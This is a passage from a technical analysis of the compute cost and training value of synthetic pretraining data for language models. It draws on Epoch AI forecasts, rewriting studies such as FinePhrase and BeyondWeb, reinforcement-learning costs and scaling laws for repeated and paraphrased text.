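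| The target model trains on the data for two epochs | 0.53 | 1.5 times |
| Half of the samples fail a quality check | 2.1 | 3.1 times |
| The target model is overtrained fivefold | 2.4 | 3.4 times |
| A tenfold gain takes 100 times more inference compute | 10.5 | 11.5 times |

The figure in the reasoning row depends heavily on what counts as data. In Epoch AI's calculation, a developer pays for ten generated tokens for each one that the target model trains on. A developer that also trains on the reasoning gets ten times as many training tokens for the same money, though a page of reasoning may teach the model less than the finished answer.

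The last row uses an exchange rate that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers as an alternative to one-for-one. At that rate, using about three times more training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, so matching a tenfold increase in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Generating data would then use most of the developer's compute.

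The overhead can also be far below 1. Tramel uses the same kind of formula and gets about 15% for one large NVIDIA dataset. The overhead was that low because a small model rewrote existing pages and did not have to produce anything beyond its own ability.

### Whether better answers make better training data

Epoch AI bases its estimate on a tenfold gain that researchers measured on test questions. The figures probably come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives the same figures for step-by-step reasoning. One of its four authors also worked at Epoch AI. The paper compares techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a model would need to improve as much without the technique.

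The comparison for step-by-step reasoning used Google's PaLM models. On two sets of math word problems, prompting the 62-billion-parameter model to reason improved results more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a roughly ninefold increase in training compute. It was smaller on other math tests, and smaller still in more recent models. The tenfold increase in the compute needed to run the model is an even rougher estimate. Davidson and colleagues based it on the example prompts, where the reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer.

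Later evidence supports the size of the gain but suggests that it takes more compute. Epoch AI's 2025 paper *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares models before and after training to reason at length and finds gains of around tenfold on math and science tests, with large uncertainty. One comparison assumes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so the tenfold gain came with 20 to 60 times as many tokens. At that ratio, the generation overhead is between 2 and 6, and total compute is three to seven times that of training alone.

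Even a reliable gain on test questions may not carry over to training data. Davidson and colleagues warn that their measure applies to particular tasks, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model generally. Longer reasoning can help a model catch an arithmetic mistake, but not recall a fact it never learned. Most pretraining text is also closer to ordinary prose than to math problems, and reasoning seems to help least with prose. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and a creative writing test was among those that barely benefited.

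The estimate also assumes that a target model trained on text of a given quality will produce text of that quality. In practice, the target will probably inherit some of the generator's mistakes and add others because its own size and data are finite. Filtering can offset this, but then the developer also uses compute to generate samples that are rejected.

Some direct evidence suggests that the gain can carry over. Davidson and colleagues describe a model that improved on several math and reasoning tests after researchers fine-tuned it on its own written reasoning. They also estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improved it about as much as ten times more training compute would have, across a range of benchmarks. Both results come from fine-tuning, which uses a small amount of data to adjust a model already trained on human text. Epoch AI's calculation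 requires the same approach to work for all of pretraining. In 2024, Epoch AI called that idea very speculative because no one had shown it working at that scale.

Epoch AI's precedent for using so much compute to generate data was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system for which DeepMind used about 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the model. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so every game produced a reliable signal. Epoch AI argues that checking work is easier than producing it in many other fields, including research papers and fiction, and that models can do much of the checking. This is plausible, but a model's judgment of a story is less reliable than the result of a Go game. When checking is imperfect, Epoch AI expects quality to level off even if the developer keeps adding compute.

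A factor of two is a reasonable rough figure for checkable tasks. For general text, it is closer to a guess, and evidence from reasoning models suggests it is too low.

### Why the 2024 forecast counted images and video instead

Epoch AI's main result was that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It did not use its doubling estimate to reach this result. It left out all synthetic data because the research was new and the results were mixed, and it relied on images and video to extend the supply of text.

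The internet holds an estimated 10 trillion seconds of video, most of it on YouTube, which has 14 billion videos averaging a little over ten minutes. It also holds about 10 trillion images. Epoch AI counts each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which gives about 400 trillion tokens, roughly as many as the web has in text. Audio adds 50 to 100 trillion at most.

The weak point in the estimate is the figure of 22 tokens per image, which comes from an unusually compact way of encoding images. Chameleon, a model from Meta, used 1,024. Epoch AI's own range is 2 to 290 tokens per image, which would put the stock of visual data anywhere from 40 trillion to 5,800 trillion tokens. A less efficient encoder produces more tokens from the same image without adding any information for a model to learn.

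Epoch AI forecasts 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, after adjusting for quality, repetition and growth. To illustrate the top of the range, it starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video, doubles the total for growth, discards 80% as low quality and assumes training on the rest for ten epochs. Ten epochs is optimistic, because Villalobos and colleagues allowed for at most a fivefold gain from repetition.

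A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's central estimate for text was 500 trillion, growing to 750 trillion by 2030, so text alone would almost be enough. Images and video provided a margin in case the estimate for text was too high. Villalobos and colleagues had concluded a few months earlier that images and video could not prevent a shortage. The two results are compatible because tripling the data allows a training run about nine times larger, and at the growth rates of the time, training runs would grow that much in a year and a half.

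In this forecast, electric power and chip supply limit compute, and data is a more distant limit. Generating data would draw on the same power and chips. If a developer had to generate all its training data, and this took as much compute as estimated, only about half of the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be left for training. However, compute for generation may be easier to find than compute for training, because training needs chips that exchange data constantly, whereas a developer can generate text at many separate sites, as Epoch AI pointed out in 2025.

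### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI had earlier left synthetic data out, but it included it in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025. The report concludes that data will not run out by 2030, although human-written text might. It uses all three ways of counting but does not combine them in one calculation.

The report counts synthetic text as an addition. It repeats the 2024 paper's figure of 100 billion a day, but in tokens instead of words, and uses it to estimate that generated text could add tens of trillions of tokens a year. It treats images, video and audio as multiplying the public stock by ten or more. The report describes what generating data requires but does not quantify it. The model may need several attempts, the developer has to simulate the environment in which the model acts, and a second model may have to judge the results.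 The report gives no figure for the total and does not repeat the doubling estimate.

Generated data adds too few tokens to support the report's conclusion. A compute-optimal run at the 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projects for 2030 needs about 580 trillion tokens. Five years of output at 100 billion tokens a day is about 180 trillion, even if all of it were useful. The report's stronger argument is that training is shifting toward reasoning, which can use a lot of compute with little human data, as with DeepSeek R1. The report does not settle whether such training improves models generally or mainly at tasks with checkable answers.

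Forecasters also can't assume that the old scaling curves hold for synthetic data. In its 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI notes that there is not enough text for pretraining runs many orders of magnitude larger than existing ones, and that filling the gap with synthetic data would probably change how performance scales.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides data shortages into three kinds in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026): too little data of a familiar type (quantity), too few examples of skilled work (quality) and no examples of some skills (coverage). The essay does not estimate the stock of data or the date it will run out. Forethought judges that shortages of quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

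Forethought mainly counts the time that generating data would add. Developers can now improve their data by paying experts or filtering the web, but once models surpass the best human examples, producing better ones will take scarce compute. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more hardware. Epoch AI's factor of two is a calculation of the compute for a single training run, while Forethought's figure is a judgment about how long a whole period of research would take.

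Token counts also do not show whether the data covers what a model needs to learn. Models learned today's AI methods from many human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI systems invent a new method, no such text about it will exist, and rewriting old web pages will not produce it. Forethought expects that models would have to write a large and varied set of examples themselves, which would take resources that current AI research does not need to spend.

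## What a useful synthetic token costs in compute

Epoch AI's estimate that generating all the training data would roughly double a developer's compute depends on one particular choice of generator and method. Other plausible choices put the generation overhead anywhere from about 1% to more than 3,000%. One formula covers the whole range:

generation compute per training token = (read + write + check) ÷ (acceptance rate × uses)

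The terms in the first bracket give the FLOP used to produce each token of finished text. A generator with G parameters uses about 2G FLOP for each token it reads or writes, including any reasoning tokens it writes that the developer later discards. A model that checks the result uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes.

Dividing by the acceptance rate, the share of samples that pass the check, counts the compute used on rejected samples toward the kept ones. The developer generates the text only once, so the number of uses is the number of epochs multiplied by the number of models trained on the data. Roberts and colleagues use the simplest version, 4G FLOP per rewritten token, which applies when the rewrite is the same length as its source and no samples are checked or rejected.

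The generation overhead is the result divided by 6N, the training compute per token. For a target model with 100 billion parameters, 6N is 600 billion FLOP. The table leaves out checking and assumes that one model trains on each token once.

| How the developer makes the data | Billion FLOP per training token | Generation overhead |
|---|---|---|
| A 2-billion-parameter model rewrites documents | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1.3% |
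| A 100-billion-parameter model rewrites documents | 4 × 100 = 400 | 67% |
| A 100-billion-parameter model writes ten tokens for each token of finished text, and 10% of samples pass | 2 × 100 × 10 ÷ 0.1 = 20,000 | 3,333%, or 33 times the training compute |

If all the training data came from the process in the last row, only 3% of the compute budget would be left for training. Even if that process supplied only 3% of the training tokens, generating them would take as much compute as the entire training run.

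Reusing synthetic data can greatly reduce these overheads. If five models of the same size each train on the data for four epochs, the overhead falls twentyfold, which takes it from 67% to 3.3% when the rewriter is the same size as the models. For models of different sizes, the overhead is total generation compute divided by total training compute.

Tramel calculated a 15% compute overhead for NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a model with 12 billion parameters wrote 1.9 trillion. That figure is for a target model with 8 billion parameters and counts only the writing. Including an equal amount of reading doubles it to 30%. For a target with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data, the overhead including reading is 2.4%, and it falls further with each additional model trained on the data.

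The formula leaves out the compute needed to build the generator. A developer who downloads an open model needs none, but some methods train a special generator. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one with about a billion parameters that first goes through reinforcement learning. Training and running it took 26.7% of the total compute for a target model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. This added 36% and 24% to the compute used for pretraining.

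### Why writing takes more chip time than its FLOP count suggests

Reading a token and writing one take the same number of FLOP, but writing usually takes longer. A model can read all the tokens of a document at once, but it has to write them one at a time, and the chip must load the model's parameters from memory again for each one.

An H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but load only about 3.35 trillion bytes from memory in that time. Each parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so in the time it takes to load a parameter, the chip could use it for about 300 tokens. To keep the chip busy, the developer has to generate about 300 documents in parallel, but memory often has no room for that many because it has to hold intermediate results for every unfinished document as well as the parameters.

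Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, measured how available memory affects the generation speed of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On a single H100, the model's parameters left enough memory for only about five full-length documents, and the chip generated 3,138 tokens per second. Splitting the model across two chips left enough memory for about 99 documents and raised output to 6,117 tokens per second per chip. The FLOP count per token was the same, but generating 10 billion tokens took 454 chip-hours instead of 885.

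The next table gives Hugging Face's best results for several models that rewrote web pages as tutorials. The last column multiplies each model's speed by 2 FLOP per active parameter and compares the result with the chip's peak. It counts only the compute used to generate text, so it somewhat understates how heavily the chips were used.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per second per H100 | Share of peak FLOP used for writing |
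|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.135 billion | 45,540 | 1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 9,200 | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8,086 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6,443 | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 billion | 6,117 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1,724 | 9% |

Large training runs often reach around 40% of their chips' peak FLOP per second. A small generator saves less chip time than its FLOP count implies because it uses a smaller share of that peak than a large generator does. Gemma 3 27B takes 16 times as many FLOP per token as SmolLM2-1.7B but only about five times as much chip time.

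Software techniques such as speculative decoding can close part of the gap. A fast method guesses the next several tokens, often by copying phrases from the source, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. This takes more FLOP but can save time. It made SmolLM2-1.7B up to 1.75 times faster, but it slowed several larger models because they paraphrased more, so fewer guesses were right.

### The measured cost of a large rewritten dataset

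Hugging Face used SmolLM2-1.7B to make FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. The model rewrote 339 million web documents in four formats: a table, a math problem, a list of questions and answers, and a tutorial. This took about 14,700 H100 hours.

The simple rule of 4G FLOP per token gives an overhead of 1.1% for a target with 100 billion parameters. However, the model read about 350 billion source tokens four times, or 2.9 tokens for each one it wrote in the rewrites, which raises the overhead to 2.2%.

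The overhead in chip time is several times what the FLOP count implies, but still a small part of the total. At 40% of peak throughput, training the target model on 486 billion tokens would take about 205,000 H100 hours, so the 14,700 hours of generation add 7%.

At $3 per chip-hour, FinePhrase cost about $44,000, or $91 per billion tokens. Tramel had estimated $14 to $35 per billion tokens for a somewhat larger rewriter on the same kind of chip, so the measured cost was roughly three to six times the estimate. Tramel expects the price to fall about tenfold with each new generation of chips. Better chips make training cheaper too, so the generation overhead would probably fall more slowly than the price.

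### How large a rewriter needs to be

FinePhrase's low compute use would matter little if small generators produced poor data. The most extensive test of this is in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced FinePhrase. They generated over a trillion tokens, using generators with between 135 million and 27 billion parameters.

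In the standard experiment, a generator rewrote web text into about 10.5 billion tokens. The researchers mixed the rewrites with an equal amount of original web text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter target model on the resulting 21 billion tokens. They averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, language understanding, math and tables. A target trained on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset, scored 13.77.

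They repeated the comparison with targets of other sizes, using Google's Gemma 3 models to turn web pages into math problems. The table gives each target's score with the 1-billion-parameter generator, then the change in points with generators of other sizes.

| Target model | Score with 1B generator | Change with 270M | Change with 4B | Change with 12B | Change with 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
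| 500M | 12.14 | −1.18 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| 1.2B | 15.31 | −1.51 | −0.25 | −0.63 | −0.55 |
| 2.9B | 15.97 | −2.17 | −1.22 | +0.43 | −0.25 |
| 6.2B | 16.85 | −2.46 | −0.16 | +0.21 | −0.16 |

Increasing the generator's size from 270 million to 1 billion parameters improved every target by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Beyond that size, scores fell more often than they rose, and the largest gain was 0.4 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the score by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so these later gains could be noise. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much chip time.

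The exception was Guided Rewrite, a complicated prompt that has the generator analyze a document and plan before rewriting it. With this prompt, a generator with 4 billion parameters scored 14.58, compared with 13.72 for one with 1 billion. Larger generators brought no further gain.

Guided Rewrite comes from an earlier project, REWIRE, which used a model with 70 billion parameters because its developers believed that rescuing low-quality pages required a large model. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on such pages and found that the larger one was not consistently better. REWIRE took about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens. FinePhrase produced 30 times as many tokens per chip-hour, and each of its four formats gave better benchmark scores than REWIRE's data.

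Datology AI's earlier *BeyondWeb* study, from 2025, put the threshold somewhat higher. It compared Llama 3 rewriters of three sizes by training 1-billion-parameter models, each on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 47.3% with a rewriter of 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Training twice on the original web text gave 45.5%. Datology AI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that rewriting works, but no obvious interest in the size of the rewriter.

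The last increase in model size, from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, raised the score by 0.4 points and took 2.7 times the compute. The choice of model family mattered more. When Datology AI tested four families with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the results differed by a full point, and the best data came from OLMo-2-7B, which itself had the lowest benchmark scores of the four.

Both studies suggest that rewriting is easy because the source supplies the facts. Their results differ on whether the rewriter needs 1 billion or 3 billion parameters, but for a target model with 100 billion parameters, using the larger rewriter only raises the overhead from 0.7% to 2%.

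It is uncertain whether the finding holds for such a target. Niklaus and colleagues' largest target had 6.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, or 3.4 tokens per parameter. That is far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20 and the hundreds that developers now use. Small errors or a lack of variety in the rewrites could matter more in a longer training run, and Hugging Face lists both longer training and larger targets as open questions.

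The finding also covers only reformatted English web text. Neither study compared generator sizes for writing without a source document, code or hard reasoning problems. For those tasks, Hugging Face itself recommends larger models and suggests that a few thousand solutions from a leading model can be more useful than millions of tokens from a smaller one.

### What checking adds

A developer can raise the average quality of generated text by rejecting more of it, but each rejection increases the compute used per token kept, and the filter may reject the wrong samples. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 math problems from each of two generators with 1.7 billion parameters. Every Qwen3 sample had the requested problem and solution, but only 68% of the SmolLM2 samples had a complete solution. The model trained on SmolLM2's data still performed better, probably because that data was more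 varied. Of the Qwen3 samples, 115 began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A filter that accepted only complete solutions would have increased the compute used per SmolLM2 sample kept by almost 50% and might have favored the worse generator.

Automatic quality scores are not a reliable substitute for benchmark results. Hugging Face compared two widely used scores for web text with the results of its 90 experiments. One score, which rates educational value, had almost no correlation with benchmark results when applied to the rewritten text. The best version of the other had a correlation of 0.61, which explains a little over a third of the variation.

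A large model can judge samples more carefully, but this can cost far more than generating them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports the costs of two post-training datasets of response pairs, which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote and a 32-billion-parameter model compared. Generation cost $15.56 of the $1,068 total for the helpfulness dataset and $12.64 of the $2,124 total for the summarization dataset. Judging made up nearly all the rest, even though tied votes removed fewer than 1% of the pairs. In cases like these, the total cost depends almost entirely on the checking term and very little on the acceptance rate.

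### Attempts at hard tasks

For math, programming and similar tasks, the acceptance rate is the generator's success rate, which can be very low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. When the generator is as large as the target, the overhead is

2N ÷ (p × 6N) = 1 ÷ 3p

if the target trains on the whole successful attempt. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, for example by dropping most of the reasoning, the overhead is ten times higher.

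| Success rate | Attempts per success | Overhead if the whole attempt is kept | Overhead if one token in ten is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 333 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 333 | 3,333 |

Unlike in rewriting, a larger generator can use less compute per success here, because compute per success is proportional to the generator's size divided by its success rate. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters solves a problem 0.5% of the time and one with 100 billion solves it 10% of the time. The larger model uses ten times as much compute per attempt but needs only a twentieth as many attempts, so each success takes half the compute.

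Low success rates also require a more accurate checker. Suppose a checker passes every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong when the success rate is 50%, but about half are wrong when it is 1%. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests can avoid this problem, but a model acting as judge often cannot.

In reinforcement learning, the developer trains on failures as well as successes, so the generation overhead doesn't depend on the success rate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N FLOP for each token of an attempt, with 2N to write it and 6N to train on it. Generation therefore adds only about a third to the training compute. Some setups also run a fixed reference copy of the model over each attempt, which adds another 2N per token.

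Failed attempts can still waste compute, because a model learns little from a problem it never solves. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the group provides no signal. With 16 attempts per problem, 81% of groups contain at least one success when the success rate is 10%. That falls to 15% of groups at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%. Each useful group therefore takes about fifty times as much compute at a 0.1% success rate as at 10%.

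Developers can limit this compute by choosing problems that the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves. They can save less by reusing attempts, because reinforcement learning works best on attempts from the current version of the model, and these soon go out of date. Successful attempts can still help train other models. After pretraining SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it almost entirely on text from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and so avoided most of the compute needed to find the solutions.

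### How the cost compares with pretraining

Few developers publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning or data generation, but token counts allow a rough estimate. At 8N FLOP per token for reinforcement learning and 6N for pretraining, the ratio for a given model is

reinforcement learning compute ÷ pretraining compute = 1.33 × (tokens of attempts ÷ pretraining tokens)

DeepSeek's R1 started from V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each trillion tokens of attempts during R1's reinforcement learning would add 9% to that pretraining compute. Epoch AI's figure for R1 is in the trillions of tokens, and if it were three trillion, the attempts would add 27%. Reinforcement learning would match pretraining compute at about 11 trillion tokens. It would match pretraining in chip time at fewer tokens, because generating tokens uses chips less efficiently than training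 does.

Generating reasoning data in advance can take much less compute. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese developer Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for GLM-4.5, which was trained on 23 trillion tokens in total. If the generator had as many active parameters as GLM-4.5, writing those tokens would have taken about 0.7% as much compute as the training. If Z.ai had discarded nine of every ten samples to get those 500 billion tokens, generating them would still have taken only about 7% as much.

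These estimates cover open models from 2025 and leave out failed experiments and the compute for running checkers and simulated environments. Hugging Face reports that a growing share of compute goes into improving training data for both pretraining and post-training, but gives no percentage.

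## How much a synthetic token is worth compared with a human one

Synthetic tokens are no use if the target model learns nothing from them, however little compute they take to generate. A developer short of text can also train on the same text again, which takes no generation compute, so synthetic data is worth making only if it improves the model more than repetition would.

### What repeated human text is worth

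The best-known law of repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs, and found that each extra pass over the same text is worth a little less than the one before. Their formula for effective data is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

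where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. They estimated R* at about 15, so after 15 repetitions another pass is worth about 37% as much as a pass over fresh text. The table applies the formula.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Average value of a repeated token |
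|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 64 | 15.8 | 23% |
| No limit | 16 | Approaches zero |

Repeating text a few times in training is almost as good as adding new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion tokens. The multiplier of 3.2 in the 2028 forecast corresponds to about 3.4 epochs, well within the range where repetition barely raises the loss.

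The formula is less reliable for many epochs because it can't describe overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen, for example in models trained for 44 epochs, but under their law the loss can only level off. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and then add a penalty to the loss. In the simplest version the penalty is

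P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. More epochs raise the penalty, and so does a model that is large for the amount of unique text.

To compare the two scaling laws, researchers trained the model that was optimal under each law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new law's model, with 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs of training, reached a loss of 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the 2023 law's model, which had 950 million parameters and trained for seven epochs. Forecasters should therefore not assume that large models can reach the sixteenfold ceiling.

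However, better training methods can reduce overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how good a model can get with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and makes memorization harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, the loss kept falling as models got larger, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

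Kim and colleagues express such gains as data efficiency, which is how many times more human text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. The loss limit of 3.17 corresponds to a data efficiency of 5.17 times. That figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, but an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached 3.75 times without extrapolation. If a 3.75-fold gain held for the largest training runs, it would delay running out of text by about 1.6 years at the forecast's growth rate. The fitted curves suggest that the gain persists with more text, though the largest dataset in the experiments had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's.

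A synthetic dataset that beats ordinary repetition may not beat repetition with strong weight decay, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal in the studies that follow.

### Measured values when generation is free

Kang and colleagues at Meta ran the broadest comparison of synthetic and human text, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to generate three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from keywords. They mixed each kind with ordinary web text in different proportions and measured loss on 14 collections of English prose and a set of Wikipedia articles.

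When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than web text alone to reach the same loss. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse.

How much a synthetic token is worth depends on what the model trains on alongside it. If each web token in the mixture counts as one, each rewritten token must be worth between 13 and 28 web tokens to explain the speedup. But a dataset made up entirely of rewritten tokens did no better than web data, which implies a value of about one, so no single exchange rate can describe both results.

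The baseline probably exaggerates the speedup too. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, and rewriting removes clutter as well as changing the wording. An ordinary quality filter could have produced some of the gain with far less compute. Web text was also plentiful in these experiments, so they measure how much synthetic data speeds up training, not how far it stretches a scarce supply.

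A finer search with about 400 models found that the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was around 30% of training tokens at every scale. For question-and-answer text, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. Synthetic textbooks worked best at under 5% in small runs and somewhat more in large ones. Curves fitted to the results suggest that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, but the experiments used much smaller models than developers now train.

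If 30% were always the best share of rewritten text in the training data, rewriting could add at most 43% to a given amount of human text, which would delay the date it runs out by about five months. But the best share should rise once the alternative to using a rewritten page is repeating an old page for the tenth time rather than using a new page.

#### Synthetic math data

Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied a narrower kind of data. Their system, SynthLLM, picks out math-related web pages, extracts concepts from them, combines concepts from different pages and has open models write questions and answers about the combinations. The researchers then continued training three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. They measured the share of problems that each model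 got wrong on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, and fitted

error = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the amount of synthetic data, D_l stands for what the model had already learned in pretraining, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted to smaller datasets correctly predicted the results with the full set, which were 60.0% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model and 71.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

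The paper's abstract states that improvement levels off near 300 billion tokens, which is 67 times the size of the largest dataset used to train any model in the study. The table shows what the fitted curves predict.

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
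| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

The curves show the smaller model overtaking the larger one at a trillion tokens, which is hard to believe and suggests that they are unreliable that far out. Scores on one benchmark can also level off even if the model could still learn more from the data, because a model that already solves most of the problems has little room to improve on that test.

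*When Does Generating More Help* (2026) points out that studies of this kind make more synthetic data by drawing on more source material, so the 300 billion figure also doesn't show how much a developer can get from a fixed set of documents. For a forecast, the study behind that figure mainly shows that synthetic practice problems improve math skills predictably up to a few billion tokens.

#### Why the value may fall with model size

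Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, come closest to measuring what a forecaster needs. (Tian Qin led this study, and Zeyu Qin led the one on math.) They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. They then added either repeated text or paraphrases, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate up to 16 paraphrases of each document.

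Their formula for effective data has the same shape as the 2023 repetition law, with one change. R*, which is also the most that derived text can ever add as a multiple of the fresh text, is no longer constant:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

D/N is the number of fresh tokens per parameter, and K, ρ and σ are fitted separately for repetition and paraphrasing. Both exponents are negative for both, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful. It falls much faster for paraphrases. The next table gives the ceilings that the published constants imply at 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

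| Parameters | Most that repetition can add | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 times the fresh text | 18 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

If the last row is right, paraphrases are almost worthless to any model of commercial size. But the model in that row is 12 times larger than any in the study. When Tian Qin and colleagues fitted their law to the two smallest sizes and used it to predict the rest, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, larger than many of the effects at issue. Their formula also caps the value of a paraphrase at that of a fresh token, so it can't account for cases where rewriting improves a bad page.

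The experiment may also have understated the benefit of paraphrasing because models in the paraphrasing runs saw each original document only once. Each added paraphrase therefore raised the share of synthetic text, which reached levels far above the 30% that worked best for Kang and colleagues. A developer would combine paraphrasing with repetition, but the study only compared the two.

Other experiments point in the opposite direction. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) measured how much synthetic text a model needs to learn the contents of a small set of documents as well as if it could look them up. According to the fitted curves, a model with 1.7 billion parameters needed 813 times the length of the originals, and one with 14 billion needed 102 times. These models could already read and write well before the additional training, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining from scratch.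 But Roberts and colleagues did pretrain from scratch, and found that rewrites still helped at 3 billion parameters. Simple paraphrases may therefore lose value as models grow, but this has not been established for synthetic data in general.

### Getting more from a fixed set of documents

Several newer methods try to raise the ceiling by changing how documents are rewritten or how the rewrites are arranged. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to the setting of 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, and their baseline, which already used many epochs and strong weight decay, had a loss of 3.55. An outside 8-billion-parameter generator rewrote each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times.

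Shuffling all the rewrites together lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text, and the gain had nearly stopped growing by the 32nd rewrite. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadocument", with the original at the end, raised this data efficiency to 1.64 times. For a second kind of megadocument, the researchers split each original into pieces, had the generator explain how each piece leads to the next, and inserted the explanations at the breaks. With 32 explanations per document, data efficiency reached 1.80 times.

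The megadocuments helped partly because the model could train on them for longer without overfitting. The best run with stitched rewrites used 32 epochs of the human text instead of 16, and drew 90% of its training from synthetic data instead of 75%. Both shares are far above 30%, as one would expect when the only alternative is to repeat the same human text again.

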